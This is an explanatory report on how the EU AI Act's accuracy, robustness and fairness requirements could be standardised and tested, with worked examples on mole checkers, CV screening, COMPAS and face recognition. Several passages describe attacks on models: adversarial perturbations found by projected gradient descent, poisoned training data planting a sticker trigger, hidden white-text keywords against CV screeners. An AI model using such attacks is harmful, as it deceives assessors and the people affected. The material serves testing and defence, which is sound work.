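Nessler and colleagues disagree. Two of them are machine-learning researchers, and the third works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company with a commercial interest in tests. Writing in 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, they complained that both the lawmakers and CEN-CENELEC had dismissed real guarantees of performance as unrealistic and too complex. In their view, the Act required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality, and would lead people to trust systems that nobody had properly assessed. They compare the test they want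 to a randomised drug trial, which can measure how often a drug works even though it doesn't help every patient.

Nessler and colleagues are right that chance errors do not rule out a threshold. The calculation behind the 2,995 cases already assumes that the system makes errors and that nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong. Gornet and Maxwell's own example of the machine component supports this, since an error rate is a probability. The influence of the training data does not rule out a threshold either, because the tester measures the finished model.

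Gornet and Maxwell's point about the situation is stronger. A test result applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the cases. If nobody can say what cases a system will face, the tester has no distribution to draw from, and if the cases keep changing, the result soon stops applying. Nessler and colleagues concede much of this. They call changing cases an unsolved problem for certification, and their method is mainly for models that stay fixed after the test. For chatbots, they would test the answers to typical first prompts, but they consider it nearly impossible to predict what a determined user could get the system to produce.

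Whether an accuracy threshold is possible therefore depends on the system and its use. A tester can verify one for a mole checker with a prescribed camera and a defined group of patients. This is harder for a CV-screening tool. Its provider could define the distribution as applications for nursing jobs at German hospitals, but applicants may start writing their CVs with a chatbot, and the tool will then process documents quite unlike those in the test.

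The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of standard. Gornet and Maxwell argue that a standard can never specify which risks are acceptable, and it is hard to see how one standard for every kind of AI could. Nessler and colleagues ask for a limit for each application but propose no figures. A general standard could require every provider to set a limit and test against it, without specifying any figures.

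### What a standard could settle

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices involved in judging whether a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what minimum to require. The AI Act requires providers to document some of these choices. They must name their metrics, explain why these are appropriate, and state the accuracy they expect overall and for particular groups of people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standard to leave the choice of metrics and levels to providers, partly because experts have not agreed on acceptable error rates.

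Measurement looks the easiest to standardise. A standard could require random and independent test cases, forbid overlap with the training data, and require a confidence bound with every percentage. It could also rule out methods that do not suit the test. The most common way to estimate uncertainty in machine learning is bootstrapping, in which the tester draws many new samples from the existing test set and measures how much the score varies. If the system made no errors on the test set, it makes none on any of the new samples either, so bootstrapping suggests that the error rate is exactly zero. The calculation with 2,995 cases avoids that mistake.

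Measuring accuracy still involves some value judgements. A test set should contain the right proportions of men and women, age groups, ethnic groups, and sick and healthy people. Getting every combination right requires a very large dataset. Testers who can't get one may balance each characteristic separately, which can give them the right share of women and the right share of Black people but hardly any Black women. Somebody has to decide which groups the test must produce results for, and the test set needs enough cases from each.

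A standard could prevent the worst choices of metric by forbidding providers to rely on accuracy alone when one outcome is rare and requiring them to report recall and precision separately. It could not set how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed melanoma, at least not with a single rule for every medical system.

The minimum acceptable accuracy depends most on how the software is used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year. If software replaces the dermatologists, it should do better than they do. If it only helps general practitioners decide whom to refer, lower accuracy may be enough. Anyone who uses doctors as the benchmark still has to decide whether the software must match the average doctor or the best one, and whether it must do so on every metric.

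In its request, the Commission says the standards should include, "where justified", metrics and suitably defined levels of accuracy for certain kinds of system. It is therefore no longer quite fair to say that the EU has given up on performance limits, although the committee can decide that few cases justify them. Two drafts in the list published by Portail Qualité are for particular tasks: prEN 18281 covers computer vision and ISO/IEC 23282 covers natural language processing. These categories are still very wide, since a computer vision standard would have to suit both a tool that checks skin moles and a camera that looks for scratches on car doors. Medicine and driving have narrower standards, some with agreed limits.

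### ISO/IEC 4213 and prEN 18229-4

ISO/IEC TS 4213, the specification with the Spanish speakers, shows how much a general document can do. It covers classification, which means sorting cases into groups such as "melanoma" and "harmless". It defines the four metrics in the table above and several others, and warns that accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the rest. It also lists statistical tests and has a chapter on reporting. Many of the tests are for comparing models, and even the best of three mole checkers may be too poor to use.

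The specification requires that test data not overlap with training data and prohibits developers from using test data to tune the model. However, it says only that test data "should" be representative of the intended use, and ISO uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. A provider could follow both strict rules and still test the mole checker on the wrong patients. The specification also has no chapter on acceptance levels, so a system cannot fail it for being inaccurate.

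A full standard, ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will replace the specification. The draft is now in the enquiry phase with ISO's members. Because it covers regression, which means predicting a number, the new standard would better suit a tool that gives each CV a score out of 100. Like the specification, it describes how to measure performance.

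The European draft on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, is at a much earlier stage. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the work to 4 August 2026 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is not specific to any sector and will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

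A standard for all sectors is unlikely to set a limit on how many melanomas a mole checker may miss. But it could require a provider to describe its application distribution, derive a limit from the risks, and test against that limit with new cases, which would address much of Nessler and colleagues' criticism. If the standard requires only a list of metrics and a justification, it will add little to the documents the Act already requires.

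### When a pass stops being valid

Suppose the mole checker fails its test, the provider changes it, and it makes no errors when the assessor tests it again on the same 2,995 photographs. This result may mean very little, because the developers now know something about those photographs. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised the 2,995 answers would pass even if it were wrong about every other mole.

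Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once a pass is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about the test cases will get into training, even if only through what the engineers remember. Fixed public datasets let researchers compare methods under the same conditions, but such a comparison does not show that a particular product works well enough in practice. An assessor can slow the leakage by keeping the test set secret, though developers still learn a little about it from each pass or fail.

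Using new cases for every test solves only part of the problem. Suppose a provider has twenty versions of its software, each with an error rate of exactly 0.1%, and tests each on its own 2,995 new cases. Every version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the versions pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An assessor who sees only the successful test cannot tell how many versions were tested, so a standard would need to make providers record every attempt. This rule would matter most for systems like the CV-screening tool, whose provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself.

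A pass can also become invalid without any change to the software. Suppose the detector from the table moves from a clinic, where 1% of patients have melanoma, to a phone app, where 0.2% of users do. If it still finds 90% of melanomas and clears 95% of healthy people, then among 10,000 app users it finds 18 of the 20 melanomas and raises 499 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 95%, but only 3.5% of its alarms are correct, compared with 15% at the clinic. The phone's camera would probably make the results worse, and no one can tell from the clinic's test by how much.

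Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, so one test before the sale is not enough. According to ISO/IEC TS 4213, one purpose of an assessment is to check the system on new data from actual use. These checks also need correct answers to compare against, which may arrive late. For example, a clinic may learn only years later that the software missed a melanoma.

Updates create a similar difficulty, because any change to a model can correct some answers and spoil others. Nessler and colleagues would allow a small number of controlled updates before a new assessment. Without a new test, though, nobody knows how an update has affected accuracy, and a provider that updates its model every week can hardly collect 2,995 new cases each time. Nessler and colleagues see no way to test the future behaviour of a system that keeps learning by itself after it is sold. In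 its request, the Commission nevertheless expects the standards to deal with the risks of such systems.

Even if a model never changes, testing it on a random sample reveals little about its accuracy on images that someone has altered to fool it, because such images do not normally come from the application distribution.

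## Robustness: proofs and tests against changed inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. A mole checker might label a photograph "melanoma" and then label it "harmless" after an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. Everyday changes, such as a tilted camera or a brighter lamp, also cause errors. A robust system keeps working under both kinds of change.

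Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate them. If a system keeps learning after the sale, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into the training. *Lost in Vagueness* points out that the article sets no metrics or acceptable limits for robustness, just as it sets none for accuracy. JTC 21's own robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, is at an early stage, so the most developed guidance is the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language software.

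Part 1 of the series, published in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is an overview of three kinds of method. Statistical methods compare a system's performance on changed and unchanged inputs. Formal methods use mathematical proof. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, as when engineers ride in a test car and note what goes wrong.

### Local robustness

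Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which need an exact claim to prove. To state one, treat a photograph as a list of numbers x₀, with three colour values for each pixel, and the network as a function f that turns the list into a label. The network is locally robust at x₀ within the radius ε if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

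The double bars stand for the distance between two photographs, commonly measured as the largest change in any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets every value rise or fall by up to two steps, in any combination. A photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with five options each, so the number of possible variants has more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, which is why people want a proof.

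The permitted changes can be defined by something other than distance, such as rotation. In an ISO/IEC example, a network correctly labels a photograph "car" and must keep that label for every rotation of the photograph up to 5 degrees. Developers must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect, but they choose how large the input range is.

A proof for one photograph does not apply to the next. A global property holds for every possible input, and developers can sometimes state one if each input number has a clear meaning. For example, networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers know which values can occur. Developers cannot do the same for photographs of moles, because no one can specify which lists of colour values are such photographs.

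### A proof by hand

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest formal methods. It replaces each number in the network with a range and works out, layer by layer, how far the results could vary. A toy network with one input x shows how it works:

h1 = ReLU(2x − 1), h2 = ReLU(2 − x), score = h1 + h2 − 1.8

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a positive score means "melanoma". At x = 1, both h1 and h2 are 1, so the score is 0.2. The provider wants to prove that the score stays positive if x changes a little.

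| Quantity | Change of up to 0.1 | Change of up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| x | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.95, 1.05] |
| h1 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| h2 | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.95, 1.05] |
| Score according to the method | [−0.1, 0.5] | [0.05, 0.35] |
| True range of the score | [0.1, 0.3] | [0.15, 0.25] |

For a change of up to 0.05, the lowest score in the method's range is 0.05, so the label is certain. For a change of up to 0.1, the range includes negative scores and the method cannot certify the label, although the true score in this region is (2x − 1) + (2 − x) − 1.8 = x − 0.8, which never falls below 0.1. The method's range is too wide because it treats h1 and h2 separately, adding the lowest h1, which occurs at x = 0.9, to the lowest h2, which occurs at x = 1.1, even though no single input produces both.

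Interval bound propagation is sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim, because the range it computes always contains the true range. It is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a true claim. Here it certifies the label only for changes of less than about 0.067, although the label holds for any change of less than 0.2. An assessor who treated "not certified" as "not robust" would reject a network that meets the requirement. To show that the network fails for some larger radius, the assessor needs a counterexample, such as x = 0.7, which gives a score of −0.1.

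If the tool splits the range and examines x from 0.9 to 0.95, from 0.95 to 1 and from 1 to 1.1 separately, the lowest scores it calculates are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, so it can now certify the full change of 0.1. Engineers call this branch and bound. With enough time it can settle many claims that a single pass leaves open, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Cutting each of 3,072 colour values in half once would produce 2^3072 pieces. Better tools therefore also track how each unit depends on the input, which in the toy network gives x − 0.8 and the exact range without splitting the range.

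### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no calculation inside the network, so it can cope with much larger ones. The provider adds random noise to the photograph many times, lets the network label every noisy copy, and uses the most common label as the system's answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each colour value. If the most common label has probability pA and the runner-up pB, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

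R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the noisy copies. Changing the photograph by a distance r shifts the copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the share of copies with the leading label falls from Φ(1.28), which is 90%, to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), and the runner-up's share rises by the same amount. The two are level at 50% when r/σ is 1.28, or r = 0.64 with σ = 0.5. For any smaller change, the leading label stays ahead.

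Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values are on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 0.64, or all 3,072 values of a small photograph to change by about 3 of the scale's 255 steps each.

The tester has to estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, with a confidence bound like those for accuracy. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike one from interval bound propagation. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 2,995 copies in a sample receive the same label, the tester can claim at 95% confidence only that pA is above 0.999, which gives a radius of about 1.5 for the same noise.

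The certificate applies to the combination of network and noise. If a provider certifies this combination but sells the network alone, perhaps because labelling thousands of copies of every photograph is slow, the guarantee does not cover its product. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides the details of the mole.

### What verification tools can prove

Researchers compare their tools for formal proofs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines branch and bound with bounds that track how units depend on the input. The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural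 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track, compared with 24 sets in 2026.

Participants vote on which tasks enter the main track, and proposers often leave out tasks that are too easy, so the 94% success rate does not show what share of the networks in use tools can verify. Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of test photographs that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has also proved that no permitted change alters the label. The table gives results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each photograph.

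| Photographs and radius | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The results at a radius of 2/255 cannot show whether the wide network or the normal one is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the photographs when analysing it. If the labels of all these photographs were stable, the wide network would reach 74.6%, while the normal one could reach at most 72.6%. If a standard set a minimum for certified accuracy, a provider could fail because its network was hard to analyse, then pass a year later with the same network and a better tool.

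Training for robustness also greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The network trained for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of unaltered photographs. A clinic would be unlikely to accept that error rate in a mole checker in exchange for protection against attacks that may never come.

A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. Three tools solved all 186 tasks on the collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters, taking less than two minutes per task. When researchers first tried these tasks, some took days. The best tool settled 160 of 200 tasks on image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Two tools solved 20 of 21 tasks on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers could vary in those tasks. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allow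 only one pixel to change.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The transformer tasks used image models with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. These limits may not last. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the tool that came second, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

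Verification tools can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list the cases in which a tool gave a wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The tool in fourth place had 94 such cases, the winner had one and Vibecheck had none. An early version of a tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers include tasks whose answers they already know, and they eventually want every tool to produce a proof that separate software can check. An assessor relying on a provider's certificate would need something similar.

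### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes specified in its claim. In one set of competition tasks, a robot has to recognise objects when its camera moves. The permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A proof for movements this small is a mathematical achievement, but a robot's camera shakes far more than that. A mole checker with a certificate for 2/255 may fail if a new lamp makes the whole photograph 20 steps brighter, or if a patient has drawn on their skin with a pen.

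For text, even describing the permitted changes is hard. In another set of tasks, researchers reworded sentences, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The tools had to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof covers the rewordings the researchers thought of, but another sentence with the same meaning may lie outside the box. The CV-screening tool that scored one-column and two-column versions of a CV differently had a fault of this kind, since the change was obvious to any reader but not small in the numbers the tool received.

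Local robustness also does not require the network's answer to be correct. The useless software that labels every mole "healthy" is perfectly robust at every photograph and for every radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the photographs that the network labels correctly.

A larger radius is not always better. If the permitted changes are big enough to turn an image of a harmless mole into one of a melanoma, the label ought to change. ISO/IEC recommends stability requirements for regions where the expected answer is known to be similar, and someone with medical expertise has to decide where such a region ends.

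Many verification methods also calculate as if numbers were exact, but processors round them. A score just above zero on one machine may fall just below zero on another. The competition's organisers re-run each counterexample with fixed versions of the software, but they warn that borderline cases may still depend on such details. If a provider proves a property on its own servers and then installs a compressed version of the network in a phone, the proof may not apply to the compressed version.

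### Weather, hospitals and road signs

Nobody has a formula for every way rain can change a picture. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is a draft on statistical methods, which use examples instead of a formula. The developer can identify the changes to test by working down from the intended use, such as by dividing a car's surroundings into weather, light and road conditions, or by working up from failures in the field. The tester then checks each change separately, as far as possible, as well as meaningful combinations, such as rain at night.

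The draft distinguishes unusual inputs within the intended use from inputs outside it. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, a noisy microphone is within the intended use and an Austrian speaker is outside it. Testing the software on Austrians doesn't oblige the provider to support them, but users can learn from the results what to expect with Austrian speakers.

A tester can measure the effect of a change in two main ways. One is the drop in performance between normal and changed conditions. The other is the share of cases in which the system reacts wrongly to the change, for instance by giving a different answer when it should give the same one. These measures can lead to different verdicts. Suppose software in a car correctly reads 960 of 1,000 road signs photographed in dry weather. When the tester adds artificial rain to the photographs, 45 correct answers become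 wrong and 20 wrong answers become correct. The software now reads 935 signs correctly, a drop of 2.5 percentage points, but it has changed its answer for at least 65 signs, or 6.5%. If the limit is 5% for both measures, the software passes on the drop in performance but fails on the share of changed answers.

The draft requires developers to set and justify a limit before the assessment, but it gives no values. Developers who don't set a limit at the start must set one during development, taking the system's baseline performance into account. This is practical, since they often can't know in advance what is achievable, but it also lets them choose the limit after learning roughly how well their system copes.

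Real data can reveal changes that a developer would not think to simulate. The verification competition includes networks that researchers trained on German road signs and also tested on Belgian and Chinese ones, using only the types of sign that the countries share. One network classified 96.5% of the German signs correctly, 88.2% of the Belgian and 81.5% of the Chinese. A smaller one scored 95.3%, 87.8% and 83.9%. The larger network was more accurate on German signs but less accurate on Chinese ones, so a ranking based on one country's signs does not reliably predict performance on another's.

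A similar test is to try a network on data from a new hospital. *Lost in Vagueness* describes a study in which researchers trained a network to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They then compared its results on other X-rays from Shenzhen with those on an American collection. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

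It can be hard to tell why performance drops in such a test. The patients and X-ray machines may differ, and in this case the diagnosis did too, because the Chinese data contained confirmed cases of tuberculosis while the American data contained features associated with the disease. ISO/IEC's draft requires that the main difference between the two datasets be the one under test, but two hospitals rarely differ in only one respect. Artificial changes avoid this problem because the tester controls what changes, but artificial rain may not look like real rain. A good assessment would use both real and artificial changes, and would include several hospitals, since results from one new hospital are a poor guide to results at the next.

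Conditions keep changing after the sale, so the draft requires regular checks on fresh data against the original limits, more often where the risk is higher. If a network continues to learn, the developer must test each updated version on both the old and the new kind of data, because a network that adapts to one hospital can get worse at another.

A system can also be robust without giving the right answer in every condition. For example, a car can hand control back to the driver when it detects fog too thick for its camera. The tester would then measure how reliably the car detects such fog. A test of the network cannot show whether the driver takes over in time.

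### Separate standards for separate uses

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that a standard for all kinds of AI cannot fill the gaps in Article 15, because "robust" is an incomplete description. Someone has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. A shop may care most that its shoplifting detector keeps catching thieves in poor light, while a parent may care most that a video filter keeps harmful videos out. The relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, a self-driving car needs protection against attackers, but an epidemiologist's virus forecast may not.

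The paper compares the tuberculosis study with one on kidney cancer to show how much the tests can differ. Both used similar types of network to detect disease in images, but in the kidney study the researchers tested the network with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, and examined whether special training made it more resistant.

The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. The kidney researchers trained their network on one collection of tissue images and tested it on another from Aachen, so they also faced a change of source, and an attacker could alter chest X-rays too. The two groups may have chosen different tests because they were interested in different questions. Both tests could be relevant to both systems, which would make the case for a general list of tests stronger than the paper allows. The paper's main point still holds, though, because even a shared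 list would leave open how strong the attacks should be and how large a drop in performance a hospital can accept.

The paper proposes a general standard that would define terms and principles, and standards for each field that would list the likely changes and their causes. The standards bodies would maintain a public collection of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and experiences. Supervised trials under the AI Act, known as regulatory sandboxes, would supplement the tests. The Commission's research centre prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, but wants them to be clear enough to apply to each use. *Lost in Vagueness* considers that combination hardly feasible.

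The paper appeared in November 2025 and describes Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series as only a plan. The draft from the following month supports much of the paper's criticism, since it contains many methods and no limits. But it also shows that a general standard can do more than define terms. A developer that follows the draft must write down the intended use, the changes it tested and the limit it set, and an assessor can check that the developer did so in the right order. If the limit is a drop of 30 percentage points, the assessor can ask for the reasons, but the draft does not prohibit a limit that large.

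A public collection of tests would not solve that problem on its own. A longer list makes it easier for a provider to find a test that its product passes, and providers have an incentive to suggest new tests that their own products pass. The standards for each field would have to make some tests compulsory. Writing those standards would also take experts and time, and JTC 21 is already late with its general standards.

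### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike the weather, can study a system's defences and look for a way around them. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a May 2026 draft on cybersecurity, addresses this part of Article 15. It covers adversarial examples, as well as attacks in which someone plants bad data in the training set, tampers with a ready-made model that the provider builds on, extracts confidential information or exploits flaws in the model. For each type, it has sections on preventing, detecting and responding to attacks, fixing the damage and limiting the consequences. It leaves the security of ordinary servers and networks to other standards.

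Random testing is a poor way to assess security. Suppose only one in a billion random changes to a photograph fools the mole checker. A tester who tries a million changes will probably find none that do. An attacker with access to the network can instead use projected gradient descent. This method calculates which small change would push the score furthest in the wrong direction, makes that change, brings the photograph back within the permitted radius if necessary, and repeats. Within seconds, the attacker may find a change that fools the checker.

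Testers can use the same method. ISO/IEC's draft suggests setting a maximum change to the input, applying known attacks and counting how many inputs the network then gets wrong. An attack that fools the network reveals a real weakness, but if the known attacks fail, a better one might still succeed. The verification competition included tasks with hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent is unlikely to find, so a network can be built to look safe under this attack when it is not. A failed attack and a formal proof are therefore very different kinds of evidence, even if a report records both as "no errors found".

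The result also depends on what the tester assumes about the attacker. A network may be robust against attackers who can only send it photographs and see the labels, but not against those who have obtained a copy of it. The draft on cybersecurity has separate clauses on these assumptions, on acceptance criteria and on red-team testing, in which experts act as attackers. Even a proof for small changes in colour values does not protect against somebody planting photographs in the training data that train the network to label any mole next to a blue sticker "harmless".

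CEN-CENELEC acknowledges these limits in the draft's introduction, which says that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks. It also says that some techniques are not yet mature for every type of system, and it allows providers to use other measures if they justify them in the technical documentation. An assessor then has to judge the justification as well as the test results.

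The provider of the CV-screening tool might test it against ten known tricks, such as hiding keywords in white text on a white background. If the tool resists all ten, the provider has good evidence about those ten on the day of the test, but applicants can share an eleventh online the following week. The test report should therefore state the test date, the attacks tried and what the testers assumed the attackers knew, so that the provider and its customers can tell when they need a new test.

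## Fairness: measurable in several ways that conflict

Accuracy and robustness tests usually report averages, which can hide the fact that most of the errors fall on one group of people. A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. Assessors can calculate one as exactly as an accuracy score, but they have many to choose from. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 study that found at least twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, many of them mathematically incompatible.

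### Three fairness metrics

Suppose an employer uses the CV-screening tool to flag applicants who are likely to quit within a year, and rejects everyone it flags. An assessor wants to know whether the tool treats younger and older applicants fairly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the main options for software that predicts crime, and they carry over to hiring:

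- Equal selection rates: the tool flags the same share of younger applicants as of older ones.
- Equal error rates: the groups have the same false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of people who would have stayed but whom the tool flags, and the same false negative rate (FNR), the share of quitters whom it misses.
- Equal predictive value: among the people whom the tool flags, the same share in each group really would quit. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision.

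An applicant who would have stayed for ten years has most reason to care about the false positive rate. The employer cares more about predictive value, because a flag that is less often correct for younger people leads to worse decisions about them. Someone worried that the firm hires hardly anyone under 30 will look at selection rates.

### Why the metrics conflict

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who would quit. Of N applicants, pN would quit, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N applicants who would stay, so N cancels out and

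FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that 50% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones would quit, and that the tool has a predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would quit | 500 | 200 |
| Quitters flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Stayers flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Predictive value | 70% | 70% |
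| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable for younger and older people, and it misses the same share of quitters in each group. But among people who would have stayed, younger people are four times as likely as older people to lose the job. The selection rates also differ.

The provider can remove the gap in false positive rates only by creating a gap in another measure. If it lowers the younger group's rate to 7.5% and the tool still catches 350 of the 500 younger quitters, 90% of the flags for younger applicants will be correct, compared with 70% for older applicants. If it lowers the rate but keeps the predictive value at 70%, the tool can catch only 87 or 88 of the younger quitters, and their false negative rate rises to 82.5%.

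The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the tool makes no mistakes. Raising the predictive value to 95% would lower the false positive rates to 3.7% and 0.9%. This would spare many people a wrong rejection, but the first rate would still be four times the second. When the predictive value and false negative rate are equal across the groups, the ratio between their false positive rates depends only on their base rates.

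### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Defendants fill in a questionnaire, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at the news organisation ProPublica tested it with scores from Broward County, Florida, and explained their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They matched the scores to court records, treated scores of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, most of whom were Black or white.

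| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had put Black defendants in the higher-risk categories almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the proper test was predictive value, which was about the same for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis checked calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and found that COMPAS passed this test too.

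Both sides had calculated their metrics correctly. Chouldechova showed that when two groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal predictive value for both must have unequal error rates. She also found a large imbalance when she used a score of 7 as the cutoff for "higher risk", instead of the journalists' lower cutoff, which some critics thought was too low.

The equation also shows that most of the gap would have remained even if COMPAS had had its overall predictive value of 61% and its overall false negative rate of 37% in both groups. The false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones, a gap of about 16 percentage points compared with the actual 22.

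The data are less certain than the algebra. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake by the journalists had left too many reoffenders in their dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. A new arrest is also an imperfect sign of a new crime. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a test that treats arrest records as the truth will not detect this.

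A tool can also pass a fairness test for one characteristic and fail it for another. ProPublica estimated that, among defendants with high scores, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who read the score the same way for both sexes would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Which error matters more depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova mainly analysed cases where a high score leads to a harsher penalty, so a false positive can keep someone in custody for months longer. US federal probation officers use a similar score partly to decide who gets extra support. A false negative may do more harm in that setting, because someone who needs support goes without it.

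### Scores for more than two groups

An assessor can report a separate number for each of two groups, but for fifty groups people usually want a summary, and the choice of summary can change which system looks fairer. Face recognition is a good example because the US standards institute, NIST, tests companies' systems on the same photographs. Its page *FRTE Demographics* reports how often each system mistakes two people for one (a false match), broken down by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. NIST sets each system's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or 30 in a million comparisons.

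Four of NIST's summary measures are:

- the rate of the worst group divided by that of the best;
- the rate of the worst group divided by the mean of all groups;
- the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality;
- the average distance of the groups from their geometric mean, on a logarithmic scale.

In an invented example with five groups, System A makes 6 false matches per million comparisons in one group and 36 in each of the other four. System B makes 18 in each of three groups and 48 in each of the other two. Both systems average 30. The table uses Howard and colleagues' version of the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two groups divided by twice the mean. Lower values are better in every row.

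| Measure | System A | System B | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group / best group | 6.0 | 2.7 | B |
| Worst group / mean | 1.2 | 1.6 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| Logarithmic spread | 0.25 | 0.20 | B |

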